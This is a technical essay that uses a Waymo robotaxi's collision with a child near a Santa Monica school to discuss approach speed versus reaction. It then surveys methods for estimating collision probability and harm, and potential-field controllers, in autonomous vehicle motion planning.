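The day was clear and dry. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to pull over. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, though Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* says first responders had reported no injuries at the scene.

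Accounts of the scene differ. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, reports that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. It puts the crash site in a school zone with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h). An adjacent school zone with a 15 mph (24 km/h) limit ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

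Waymo defended the car five days later in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company wrote that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If those figures are right, the car struck her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

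NHTSA wrote in its notice that it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby. It will also examine how the car is intended to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits.

### Reaction and approach speed

The two positions are compatible, because Waymo's figure concerns the reaction while NHTSA's question concerns the approach. Waymo's own researchers had made the same distinction four years earlier. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2022) separates collision avoidance, which is urgent braking or steering once a conflict has begun, from conflict avoidance, which keeps a driver from entering the conflict. Its examples of conflict avoidance include following distance, obeying the speed limit and managing occlusions.

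One study compared Waymo's software with a simulated human called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It used reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and selected the 16 in which the software, replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, still met a conflict. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the serious injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%. NIEON started every run at the speed the Waymo software had chosen, so the comparison isolated the reaction and could not show whether the software was driving too fast.

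Waymo's statement about Santa Monica does not name its model, but Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, interprets the company's case as relying on NIEON-style reasoning in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He objects that the model does not account for whether the computer should have been more cautious before the child came into view, and he calls a child emerging from among stopped cars an everyday event at a school drop-off. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Koopman would compare the car with a "careful and competent" driver, who slows down in such a scene because a child might run out.

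If NIEON produced the 14 mph figure, the hypothetical human driver was already going 17 mph when the girl appeared. The figure is then good evidence that the car braked faster than a person would have, but it doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed.

Braking removes the same amount of v² over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. The braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would therefore have stopped it from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph, which is about 1 mph below its actual approach speed. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone that had just ended, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare. This does not prove that a slower car would have missed her, because it would also have been somewhere else when she ran out.

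The speed that Waymo's car chose can be defended. It was 8 mph below the limit at the point of impact, and police told the Santa Monica Daily Press (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*) that the child had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. But children and a guard were in view, and slowing from 17 to 12 mph would have added about 1.1 seconds for every 20 metres of street. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an independent review by Understanding AI, found it unclear whether the car should have been more cautious.

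Waymo does not judge its cars by reaction alone. The 2022 paper *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes the comparison with NIEON as one of several acceptance tests, which does not rule out a separate check on approach speed. The predictions the Santa Monica car's software made on 24th Street are not public. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the planned paths and the predicted movements of other road users. It also asked how the cars detect children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

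Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion. The NTSB was still investigating the probable cause when it released its summary on March 3, 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November 9 about a separate inquiry, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the crash but gives no outcome.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

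A sceptic can accept everything so far and still deny that there are two distinct approaches. A designer could gradually turn a reactive method into a planner by lengthening its horizon from 2 seconds to 8, replacing its straight-line forecast with a probability distribution, and letting it brake gently as well as hard. No single change would mark the point where it became a planner. ACAS X, an aircraft system that weighs the drawbacks of an alert against the probability of a collision, already has some of a planner's features.

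Waymo's recent work strengthens the objection. In June 2026, Waymo and researchers at Delft University of Technology published ReD ("Reference Driver"), a successor to NIEON (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also models how a careful driver updates beliefs as a situation develops, handles uncertainty about what others intend, and chooses between braking and swerving. According to Waymo, it can model both a driver who anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict and one who makes a last-second manoeuvre. If one mechanism can produce both kinds of behaviour, the mechanism cannot be what distinguishes them.

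The objection is correct on that point, but the argument loses little without a sharp boundary. Two properties still determine what a system can do on the example street. The first is whether the possible presence of an undetected person can affect the car's movement. A system that uses only detected objects will drive past the van at 30 km/h however long its horizon is. The second is whether the system chooses the car's ordinary speed or takes it as given, as ACAS X does with the flight path and NIEON did with the speed of Waymo's software. A "reactive" system that sets the ordinary speed from the estimated chance of undetected people does the job of a risk-aware planner, whatever it is called.

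A harder objection is that a speed limit can control approach speed without any estimate of risk. If the 15 mph zone on 24th Street had extended another 12 metres and the car had kept to the limit, its braking that morning would have been enough to stop it. The crash therefore strongly supports choosing the approach speed carefully, but gives much weaker support for calculating it from probabilities.

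Any advantage the planner has over a fixed limit would have to come from distinguishing riskier streets from safer ones. Driving past every parked van at 20 km/h adds two minutes per hundred vans, and nearly all of them hide nobody. A planner that could identify the few that do hide someone would save most of that time at little extra risk, but one that guessed badly could be both slower and more dangerous than following the limit. Comparative studies are needed to determine which of these outcomes real planners achieve.

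## Estimating how likely and how harmful a collision would be

A planner must distinguish risky vans from harmless ones to know when to slow down. It forecasts where other road users might be, calculates how often those forecasts put someone in the car's path, and estimates how serious the injury from a collision would be.

### Forecasts with several possible intentions

A forecast with a separate bell curve for each possible intention can give a very different collision probability from a forecast with a single wide curve. For example, suppose a delivery robot will pass a pedestrian in a few seconds. The pedestrian has a 90% chance of still being at the kerb and a 10% chance of being 3 metres into the road, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in either case. If the robot's path covers the strip between 2.5 and 3.5 metres from the kerb, the collision probability is about 9%.

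Fitting one wide bell curve to the same forecast would centre it 0.3 metres from the kerb, with a standard deviation of 0.95 metres, and the estimated collision probability would drop to 1%. The single curve would also give a 19% chance that the pedestrian will be between 1 and 2 metres from the kerb, compared with 0.04% in the two-part forecast. A robot using the single curve would therefore steer away from ground that is almost certainly empty and towards the place where the pedestrian might be.

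In *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) calculate a collision probability for each behaviour a person might choose, such as waiting or walking, and multiply it by the likelihood of that behaviour. They can add the results for one person because the person cannot do both at once.

### People the sensors cannot see

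A forecast for a person who may be hidden by the van has to include the chance that nobody is there. The probabilities of the person's possible positions therefore add up to the chance that somebody is there, perhaps 2%, rather than the 100% for a visible person. This chance should fall as the car approaches and sees more empty space. If a hidden person is equally likely to be anywhere in a 4-metre space in front of the van, and the car sees that 3 metres of it are empty, the chance drops from 2% to about 0.5%.

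Most people who stand behind a van do not walk in front of a car, so presence alone overstates the danger. One way round this is to estimate how often people step out carelessly. Say that one person a minute crosses beside this van on a busy shopping street, and that one in a hundred of them does so without looking. At 30 km/h, the car spends about 0.52 seconds in the position from which it could not avoid hitting such a person head-on. The chance that somebody steps out in that time is

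(0.52 / 60) × 0.01

or about 1 in 11,500. On a quiet street where one person crosses every 12 hours, it is about 1 in 8 million. A fixed speed limit treats the two vans alike, although one is 720 times as dangerous as the other.

The calculation depends mostly on how often people cross there and how often they fail to look, and the car's sensors can measure neither. A planner would have to estimate both rates from traffic counts, crash records or earlier drives along the same street, and a tenfold error would not be surprising. The assumed walking speed also matters, because someone who steps out at a slow walk gives the car more than twice as long to react as a runner does.

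### The car's own position error

The ego vehicle may not be exactly where its software places it, and it will not follow the planned trajectory perfectly. A collision depends only on the distance between the ego vehicle and the other road user, so a planner can work with the difference between their positions, as *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021) does. If the errors in the two positions are Gaussian and independent, the difference is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

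Suppose that a car is passing a cyclist with 1.0 metre between them, and that the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The probability that the gap closes at that moment is

P = Φ(−d / σ)

where d is the gap, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. Here Φ(−2.5) is 0.6%. If the car's own position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the combined figure is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 metres, and Φ(−2) is 2.3%. Ignoring the car's own error would understate the collision probability by a factor of nearly four.

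Planners differ in which errors they ignore. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle's position and speed are known exactly. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, Patil and Tanaka (2021) instead assume that the obstacles are fixed and known, and that only the robot's position is uncertain. The robot's position error grows with the distance it travels, while a controller keeps steering it back towards the planned path.

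Adding the two errors can also go too far. If the car's laser scanner measures the distance to the cyclist directly, an error in the car's position on the map shifts both of them equally and cancels out. Counting it again would make the car too cautious. (The case in which greater uncertainty makes the computed probability fall, instead of rise, comes up in the section on how risk-aware planners fail.)

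### From positions to a collision probability

Two road users collide when the areas they cover overlap. For one moment in time, the collision probability is

P = ∫ p(x, y, θ) dx dy dθ, taken over A

where x and y give the other road user's position relative to the car, θ is its heading, p is the forecast probability density, and A is the set of positions and headings at which the two bodies overlap. Speed does not appear, because the forecast positions already reflect it.

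When the headings are known, the collision probability for simple shapes is easy to calculate. Two cars, each 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, are side by side with half a metre between them. If the other car's sideways error has a standard deviation of half a metre, the collision probability is 16%. But if the other car has turned 10 degrees towards the first, its front corner is 0.38 metres nearer and the probability is 40%. Formulas that leave out the uncertainty in heading can therefore be badly wrong at close range.

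Tolksdorf and colleagues' 2025 method includes the heading and replaces each car with a row of overlapping circles. For a car of length l and width w, covered by N circles, the smallest radius that works is

r = √((l / 2N)² + w² / 4)

A single circle covering a 4.5-metre car needs a radius of 2.46 metres and sticks out nearly a metre and a half on each side. Three circles need a radius of only 1.25 metres each and stick out 25 centimetres. For each possible position of the other car, a formula gives the ranges of headings at which one of its circles would touch one of the first car's. The program merges overlapping ranges to avoid counting a heading twice, then adds up the probability of the merged ranges over a grid of positions. Since the ranges depend only on the shapes of the cars, the program can compute them before the journey starts.

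Circles that cover the whole car touch whenever the cars touch, so a collision probability calculated exactly from the circles is never below the true one. In simulated encounters, Tolksdorf and colleagues found little benefit from using more than three circles. Using two instead of three changed the estimated probability by up to about ten percentage points when cars passed each other in neighbouring lanes.

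The guarantee does not fully hold for the computer program, which approximates the integral by summing over a limited number of points. The timing tests used a 20 by 20 grid. At a distance of 3.5 metres, neighbouring grid points are more than a metre apart, so most of the probability in a forecast with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres could fall between them.

### Monte Carlo sampling

The main alternative is to draw a large number of random positions and headings from the forecast and count how many produce a collision. This is Monte Carlo sampling, and it works for any shape and any forecast. Its weakness is random error. With N samples and a true probability p, the estimate has a standard deviation of

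√(p × (1 − p) / N)

For the cyclist with a 0.6% collision probability, an estimate from 1,000 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.24 percentage points, or 40% of the probability itself. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples will contain no collisions. Estimating that probability to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 100,000 samples.

In Tolksdorf and colleagues' 2025 tests, estimating collision probability with 10,000 samples took about 23 times as long as the three-circle method, and 1,000 samples took about twice as long. They then put both methods into a planner that had to overtake a slower car while keeping the collision probability at each time step below 20%. With 1,000 samples, eight runs with identical settings produced eight different trajectories, and in four of them the planner reached a point where it could find no plan that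 met the limit. The three-circle version produced smooth trajectories at three levels of uncertainty and always found a plan that met the limit.

The failures happened because the estimate changed each time the optimiser recalculated it, so a plan just inside the limit could be outside it a moment later. Reusing the same random draws throughout a planning cycle would remove that variation, although the estimate could still be wrong. The test had only one overtaking scenario. It is good evidence that drawing new samples for each estimate works poorly with a hard limit, but it does not rule out sampling in general.

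*Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (Ichter, Schmerling and colleagues, 2016) speeds up sampling by running it on a graphics processor, which can test many samples at once. The program replaces nearby obstacles with flat walls, so each check only compares a position with a boundary. It uses 128 samples to compare candidate plans for a simulated drone, then checks the most promising ones with full simulation. It considered more than 100,000 partial plans in about a tenth of a second. However, 128 samples represent rare events poorly, so for a target collision probability of 0.1%, the search had to keep plans whose rough estimates were up to ten times the target.

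Collision probability is harder to estimate for robot arms because they have more ways to move. For an arm with seven joints, *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) found plain Monte Carlo sampling too slow for real-time use, even with one of the fastest collision checkers.

Learned traffic predictors often supply only a set of sampled futures, without a formula for their probability distribution. Sharma (2026), in *Sample-efficient risk-aware trajectory optimization leveraging maximum mean discrepancy*, looks for a small subset that represents the whole set well, including the balance between likely and unlikely manoeuvres. For each future, the program measures how far the car would intrude on the other road user's space, with zero meaning no collision. It scores a trajectory by how much the distribution of these values differs from one in which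 every value is zero. In simulations, this led to lower collision rates than other sample-based measures. The score is useful for ranking trajectories, but it is not a probability, so it can't be compared directly with how often collisions happen.

Collision estimates must be fast because each planning cycle needs many of them. On a newer laptop, the three-circle method took 0.42 milliseconds to compute the estimate for one road user at one moment. With five road users and 40 time steps, a single trajectory would take 84 milliseconds. A planner that runs ten times a second has only 100 milliseconds per cycle for all its work. The overtaking test had only one other car and ten time steps. A busier street would need parallel processing or a quick check that skips road users too far away to matter.

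### Several road users

If road users move independently, the probability of hitting at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the probability of hitting each of five pedestrians is 1% and they move independently, the probability of hitting at least one is 4.9%. Adding the five probabilities gives 5%, which is slightly too high but quick to compute, and the sum is never lower than the true probability. If the five are friends who will all cross or all wait, the probability of hitting at least one may be little more than 1%.

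Taking the average instead is a mistake if the result is meant to be a collision probability, and Steppich and Gerdts warn that it can make the figure implausibly low. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* divides its total risk by the number of road users, but Tolksdorf and colleagues use the result as a cost, not as a probability. Still, if the car is endangering one pedestrian and nine others come into view far away, the cost of that danger falls to a tenth while the cost of delay stays the same. The planner is then less likely to slow the car, even though the pedestrian is in just as much danger.

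### Many moments in time

A 4-second forecast with a step every 0.1 seconds has 40 steps. If the collision probability at each step is 0.1%, the probability of a collision during the 4 seconds could be between 0.1% and 4%, depending on how the collision risks at different steps are related.

If the chance of a collision is 0.1% at each of 40 steps, the total chance is between 0.1% and 4%. It is 0.1% if the same forecasting error causes every collision, so that a cyclist who is a metre closer than expected is in the way at all 40 steps, and otherwise at none. It is 4% if a different error causes the collision at each step, because the chances then add up. Treating the steps as independent gives 3.9%. Real traffic is usually nearer the lower end, because a cyclist who is too close now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later.

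Adding up the collision probabilities from each time step also makes the total depend on how finely the software divides time. With a step every 0.05 seconds, there are 80 steps, and the total doubles to 8% even though nothing on the road has changed.

A better method counts only new collisions. Suppose that whenever the two bodies overlap at one step, there is a 90% chance that they also overlapped at the step before. Each step then adds only 0.01 percentage points of new collision probability, and the total is at most 0.1% + 39 × 0.01%, or 0.49%. Written out, the bound is

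P ≤ Σ P(Eₜ) − Σ P(Eₜ₋₁ and Eₜ)

where Eₜ means that the bodies overlap at step t. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling [with Appendices]* (2020) uses the same idea without fixed steps, by adding up the probability that enters a collision during each interval.

Patil and Tanaka compared such bounds on 100 robot paths planned in randomly generated environments, using 100,000 simulated runs of each path as the reference. They call the bound above a simplified form of Hunter's bound.

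| Method | 40 steps at 0.1% each | Mean error in Patil and Tanaka's test | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single step (lower bound) | 0.1% | 40.1 points | 0.01 s |
| New collisions only (upper bound) | 0.49%, if 90% of overlaps persist | 10.3 points | 0.18 s |
| Sum of all steps (upper bound) | 4% | 40.6 points | 0.01 s |
| Simulation | Depends on the forecast | Reference | 46.8 s |

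Hunter's full bound, which chooses the best pairs of steps instead of always pairing neighbours, reduced the error to 8.6 points but took 2.4 seconds. The planned paths avoided the obstacles but had no safety margin, so many probably had a high chance of collision. The errors would be smaller in absolute terms for a car whose collision probability is well below 1%. The ranking is still informative, since the sum was no more accurate than using only the single worst moment.

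All of these methods can also miss collisions that happen between steps. A car travelling at 30 km/h moves 0.83 metres in 0.1 seconds, which is unlikely to matter. With half-second steps it moves 4.2 metres, far enough to pass through a pedestrian's position without the method detecting a collision. Ichter and colleagues point out that, for this reason, even summing the collision probabilities of all steps is not certain to overestimate the risk.

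Sampling whole futures avoids both problems. The program follows each sampled cyclist from start to finish and checks whether the car touches them at any point, so the links between steps are already included. The same check can cover all road users together. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) compares this with the sum, which for five road users and 40 steps would leave each of the 200 combinations only 1/200 of the total collision probability the planner allows. A later section covers how planners set that total.

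### A map that adds road users and time together

Steppich and Gerdts add everything up in one map. Their program converts each road user's occupancy distribution into a smooth surface and adds the surfaces together, which gives a map λ(x, y; t) that changes with time. For any trajectory, it then adds up the part of the map that lies inside a disc moving with the car:

Λ = ∫∫∫ λ(x, y; t) dx dy dt

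The smooth surface helps because many optimisers follow the slope of the cost, which is useless or misleading where a forecast has sharp edges or flat areas. A smoother fit is easier to search but loses more of the forecast's detail.

Steppich and Gerdts tested three versions of the map on a simulated car that had to travel 60 metres in 5 seconds while two vehicles crossed its path. They varied the car's starting position slightly between runs. The smoothest version cut the average solving time by 50% compared with the one that fitted the forecast most closely, and a compromise between the two cut it by 33%. They did not report how often the car would have collided, so the results don't show whether smoothing makes planning safer. Smoothing can also make the map's values lower than the original forecast in places. They considered forbidding this but decided a ban would make the car too cautious.

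Steppich and Gerdts describe Λ as the expected number of collisions, but it is the expected time that other road users spend inside the disc. The map gives a probability per square metre. Adding it up over the disc gives a probability, and adding that up over time gives a value in seconds. If a pedestrian is certain to be inside the disc for 2 seconds, Λ is 2 seconds, although there is only one collision.

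A planner that was free to choose its speed could lower Λ by driving faster past a hazard. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody is standing in the road ahead, and the disc is 5 metres across. At 30 km/h, the disc takes 0.6 seconds to pass over that spot, so Λ is 0.006. At 60 km/h it takes 0.3 seconds, so Λ is 0.003, although the collision probability is still 1% and the impact would have four times the energy. The car in the test had little room to do this because it had to cover a fixed distance in a fixed time.

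Their two alternative formulas have related faults. One gives the chance of avoiding an obstacle as 1 minus the same integral, which for the pedestrian above would be −1. The other divides the integral by the length of the horizon, so a certain collision in which the overlap lasts 1 second out of 5 is given a probability of 20%. To give an expected number of collisions, the map would have to count road users entering the disc, as the method that counts only new collisions does. If N is that expected number and collisions occur independently, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−N).

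### How harmful the collision would be

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* extends the three-circle method to include harm. Each car has a front, a middle and a rear circle, so two cars have nine possible pairs of circles, each with its own harm function. If several pairs overlap at once, the program averages their harms. The risk is the same integral as before, with each possible collision multiplied by its harm.

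The harm function in the worked example comes from the energy of the impact:

harm = w × (mₑ × mₒ) / (2 × (mₑ + mₒ)) × V

where mₑ and mₒ are the masses of the ego vehicle and the other road user, and w is a weight for the parts that meet. V depends on their speeds vₑ and vₒ. It is vₑ² + vₒ² for a head-on collision, vₑ² − vₒ² when the ego vehicle runs into the back of the other, and the square of the striking vehicle's speed for a collision with the side. The weights are 20 for a front hitting a middle section, 5 for front against front, and 1 for everything else. The designers chose them by hand.

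In five simulated collisions, the calculated risks followed the weights. A car struck at the driver's door had a peak risk of 1.21 × 10⁵, compared with 1.07 × 10⁵ when struck near the front and 0.69 × 10⁵ near the rear. Calculating risk with harm included took 0.43 milliseconds, 0.008 more than calculating the collision probability alone. The calculation is therefore fast and responds to the point of impact, but its results were not compared with real injuries.

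The speed term also departs from basic physics. The energy available to cause damage depends on the square of the closing speed, which is (vₑ + vₒ)² in a head-on collision and (vₑ − vₒ)² in a rear-end one. Two of the simulated cases involve 1,000 kg cars travelling at 15 and 5 metres a second. Before weighting, the formula gives 62.5 kilojoules for the head-on collision and 50 for the rear-end one. Calculating from the closing speeds gives 100 and 25. A planner using the formula would rate the head-on crash as only slightly worse, although it releases four times the energy.

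Energy is an even poorer guide to harm when the two sides differ greatly in mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the formula gives about 2.6 kilojoules, compared with 26 kilojoules for hitting a stationary car of the same mass. By this measure, the pedestrian collision is a tenth as harmful, unless the weights make up the difference. But injuries come largely from the sudden change in a person's own speed. If the car and the pedestrian move on together after the impact, the car slows by 1.5 km/h and the pedestrian speeds up by 28.5 km/h.

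A planner therefore needs a separate harm function for each type of road user, and injury statistics are the natural source. In a 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft estimated that the average risk of death for a pedestrian hit by a car in the United States reaches 10% at 37 km/h, 25% at 51 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h. A curve that passes close to these points is

h(v) = 1 / (1 + exp((68 − v) / 14))

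where v is the impact speed in km/h and h is the probability of death. Applying the same curve to people inside a car would greatly overstate their danger, since the car's structure, seat belts and airbags protect them. The curve covers only deaths, and a planner that also counts injuries has to decide how many of them equal one death.

The curve is unreliable at very low speeds. It gives a 0.8% chance of death at a speed of zero, so a robot moving slowly through a crowd would treat contact that could barely cause a bruise as a serious danger. Designers have to set the curve to zero at walking pace or choose a different shape.

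Finally, the impact speed may be well below the planned speed, as it was when emergency braking slowed the car from 30 to 23 km/h on the example street. The curve gives a 6.2% chance of death at 30 km/h and 3.9% at 23 km/h, so a planner that ignored the braking would overstate the harm by about 60%. Simulating the braking in each possible collision, using the emergency layer's actual reaction time, would give a more accurate estimate.

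## Potential-field controllers: from repulsive forces to risk maps

A planner can store its estimates of danger as a potential field, a surface over the road that is high in places the car should avoid and low at its destination. Engineers first used potential fields to make robot arms react faster, without estimating probabilities, and later adapted them for planning.

### Khatib's field of forces

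Robot arms of the early 1980s usually followed a collision-free path that a separate program had computed beforehand. That program was far slower than the arm, so the arm could not respond quickly when something got in its way. Khatib's *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986) moved collision avoidance into the controller. In this method, the goal attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and the controller applies the sum of these imaginary forces.

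The forces come from two kinds of potential. The attractive potential grows with the distance D to the goal:

U = ½ × k × D²

The repulsive potential acts only within a cut-off distance ρ₀ of an obstacle:

U = ½ × η × (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ is less than ρ₀, and 0 otherwise

Here ρ is the distance to the nearest point of the obstacle, and the constants k and η set the strength of each potential. The force is the negative slope of the potential, so it always points downhill. This gives a pull of k × D towards the goal and a push away from the obstacle of

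η × (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) / ρ²

A 1 kg robot starts at rest, with its goal 3 metres straight ahead and a post half a metre to its left. If k is 1, η is 0.5 and ρ₀ is 1 metre, the pull is 3 newtons forwards and the push is 0.5 × (2 − 1) / 0.25, or 2 newtons, to the right. After 0.1 seconds the robot is moving forwards at 0.3 metres a second and to the right at 0.2, so it is heading 34 degrees away from the goal. If the post were a quarter of a metre away, the push would be 24 newtons, and it grows without limit as the gap closes.

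Khatib added a damping force proportional to speed, so that the robot would settle at the goal, and a speed limit for long movements. When there are several obstacles, the controller adds up their repulsive forces. He demonstrated the method on a PUMA 560 industrial arm, which used a camera to detect and avoid moving obstacles. Its controller updated the forces 225 times a second.

This is reactive collision avoidance, with the cut-off distance as its danger threshold. Khatib wrote that the cut-off should depend on the robot's speed and on how hard it can brake, much as an emergency braking threshold does. He intended the method to complement planning, and suggested that a planner choose intermediate goals and leave the detailed avoidance to the field.

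On the example street, Khatib's field would push the car away from the van whether or not the van could hide somebody. If the cut-off distance were 2 metres, the push would point partly backwards as the car approached the van's rear corner, slowing the car. Once the car passed the front corner, the push would point partly forwards. Unless a speed limit prevented it, the car would then speed up just where a hidden pedestrian might step out.

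### Traps and oscillations

Koren and Borenstein, two engineers at the University of Michigan, built a controller of this kind for a mobile robot and then gave it up. They explained why in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (1991). Their controller divided the robot's surroundings into 10-centimetre cells and raised a cell's "certainty value" whenever a sonar echo suggested an obstacle there. Each cell repelled the robot with a force proportional to its certainty value and inversely proportional to the square of its distance. For the experiments, they switched off the sonar and entered the obstacles by hand so they could repeat each run exactly. The robot, CARMEL, weighed 125 kg and had a top speed of 0.8 metres a second.

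A robot can get stuck before it reaches its goal. Suppose the 1 kg robot has a long wall half a metre ahead of it, instead of a post beside it, and the goal is behind the wall. The wall's push grows as the robot approaches, and it balances the goal's pull when the robot is 45 centimetres from the wall. The robot stops there, because a small movement in any direction would raise its potential. Khatib had already acknowledged that such low points in the potential, called local minima, can stop a robot in a cluttered space.

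Doorways cause trouble for a similar reason. Each doorpost pushes the robot partly sideways and partly backwards. The sideways pushes cancel out, but the backward pushes add up, so the robot may turn away from an opening that is wide enough for it.

A robot moving at speed may also start to weave. It takes time to measure its distance from a wall and to turn its wheels, so by the time it has steered away it has gone too far, and the pull of the goal brings it back too sharply. For a robot travelling almost parallel to a wall, Koren and Borenstein showed that the motion is stable only if

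N × V × (τ + T) < 1

where V is the speed, τ is the lag in the steering, T is the time between measurements, and N is how much the commanded heading changes for each metre that the robot moves sideways. CARMEL had a steering lag of 0.3 seconds and took a measurement every 0.065 seconds. At its top speed, the commanded heading could therefore change by at most about 20 degrees for every 10 centimetres of sideways movement. For a car with the same delays at 30 km/h, the limit would be about 2 degrees.

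In one run, a break in a wall made CARMEL weave. In a narrow corridor, where both walls repelled it, the weaving grew until the robot crashed. Koren and Borenstein's formula for corridors, with their values, gives a minimum width for stable motion of about 1.7 metres, roughly twice the width of the robot. Doubling the speed would raise this minimum to about 2.1 metres.

A weaker repulsive force would have reduced the weaving, but they had already chosen the weakest one that let CARMEL avoid a small obstacle directly ahead at full speed. They warned that this problem does not show up in simulations or on slow robots, and replaced the method with their vector field histogram.

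Later designs removed the traps more successfully than the weaving. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* (Kim and Khosla, 1992) builds the field from harmonic functions, whose value at any point equals the average of the values on a small circle around it. No point in open space can therefore be lower than all the points around it, so the robot has nowhere to get stuck. The method requires a known environment and does not address delays in sensing and steering, and Kim and Khosla tested it only in simulation. Koren and Borenstein had earlier handled traps by having the robot call a route planner whenever it detected that it was stuck.

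### Using the field as a cost

A force depends only on the field where the robot is now. As Steppich and Gerdts point out, this makes it awkward to add requirements such as a smooth ride or a limit on how sharply the path may bend. Model predictive control avoids the problem by treating the height of the field as a cost. *MC-Risk* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which the planner looks for the controls that minimise

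J = α × Σ R(xₜ, t) + β × Σ uₜ² + γ × Σ (uₜ − uₜ₋₁)²

R(xₜ, t) is the value of the field at the car's planned position at time t. The controls uₜ are the steering and acceleration commands, and the other two terms discourage strong or abrupt commands. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between risk, effort and comfort. The limits on steering and speed are separate constraints that every plan must satisfy. *MC-Risk* presents this formulation as an example and leaves driving tests to future work.

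Because R changes with time, the planner can use a forecast of where other vehicles will be when the car gets there. Planning ahead also removes some traps. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre a second faces the middle of a wall 6 metres long, with its goal 3 metres ahead on the far side. The route round the wall is about 9 metres. If the planner scores plans by how close they end to the goal, then with a 3-second horizon the detour scores worse than standing still, because the robot has only moved sideways. With an 8-second horizon, the detour ends 1 metre from the goal and scores better. An optimiser that follows the slope of the cost can still get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle if its first guess passes on that side.

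Adding up the field over time steps has the same fault as Steppich and Gerdts' map. A car that passes the van faster spends fewer steps beside it, so the sum is lower.

*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026), which deals with danger from areas the car cannot see, multiplies the height of the field by the square of the speed. If the trajectory points are evenly spaced in time, the total penalty for passing the van is proportional to speed, so it is a third lower at 20 km/h than at 30. This gives the planner a reason to slow down for someone it cannot see, which Khatib's field could not do. However, the penalty still grows more slowly than the expected impact energy calculated earlier for a runner, which grows with the cube of the speed.

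Another solution is to use a hazard field only to choose the car's position on the road. *A Risk-aware Spatial-temporal Trajectory Planning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this and chooses the car's speed with a separate graph of distance against time.

### When a field measures risk

Many authors call their fields "risk fields", but a field measures risk only if its height is calculated from the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause. The height should double if a new forecast makes a collision twice as likely, and double again if the harm doubles. A field whose height depends only on distance and on constants chosen by its designers is a tuned distance penalty.

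The "risk potential field" in *Adaptive Evolution Factor Risk Ellipse Framework for Reliable and Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) starts from the straight-line distance between two vehicles, so it is essentially a distance penalty. In *RCP-RF* (2023), Tan, Wang and Zhong take a weighted sum of separate fields for roads, vehicles and pedestrians. The height of the road field depends on the distance to the road's edges and markings and on constants that, for example, give a double line a higher peak than a dashed one. The MPPI planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes its risk cost from the predicted probability density of other road users' positions. This cost represents the probability of a collision but not its harm.

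### A field made from probability and energy

Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic field approach for motorway driving risk assessment*, come closer to a true measure of risk. For each nearby vehicle, the height of their field is

R = p × ½ × M × (β × Δv)²

where p is the collision probability, M is the mass of the ego vehicle, Δv is the closing speed, and β is the other vehicle's share of the combined mass. If the two vehicles move on together after the impact, β × Δv is the change in the ego vehicle's own speed.

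To find p, Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues assume that the other vehicle's acceleration over the next few seconds follows a bell curve, and work out which accelerations would put it in the ego vehicle's predicted position. In an earlier example, a car was 5 metres behind a lorry, both at 100 km/h, so time to collision had no finite value. The gap closes if the lorry brakes steadily at more than 1.1 m/s² for 3 seconds. With their default standard deviation of 0.7 m/s², the chance of this is about 6%.

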